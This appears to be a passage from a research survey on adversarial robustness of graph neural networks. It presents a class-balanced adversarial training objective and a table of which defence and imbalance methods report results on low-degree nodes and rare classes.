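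Class-balanced adversarial training against real attacks would combine equal class weights with the worst change that an attacker could make to each node:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{v \in c}\;\max_{G' \in B(v)} \text{loss}\big(f_\theta(G')_v,\, c\big)$$

$f_\theta$ is the model, and $B(v)$ contains every version of the graph the attacker could produce within the budget for node $v$. Ordinary adversarial training averages over all labelled nodes, so it can achieve a low loss while leaving a rare class exposed. The balanced version prevents this as long as the labels are correct. None of the methods here has undergone such a test, and the formula offers no protection if the attacker has changed $c$.

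The table shows which of the experiments report results for low-degree nodes or rare classes.

| Method | Attack or corruption | Results by degree | Results that reflect rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| De2GNN | False edges | Yes | No |
| ProGAP | False edges, including adaptive attacks | No | No |
| GPromptShield | False edges, including attacks adapted to other defences | No | No |
| Reweighting and balanced softmax | None | No | Balanced accuracy |
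| GraphSB | None | No | F1 score |
| GraphIFE | None from an outside attacker | No | Accuracy on rare classes |
| CoLAT | False labels | No | No |
| GDeR | Random feature noise | Not applicable | Macro F1, without the noise |
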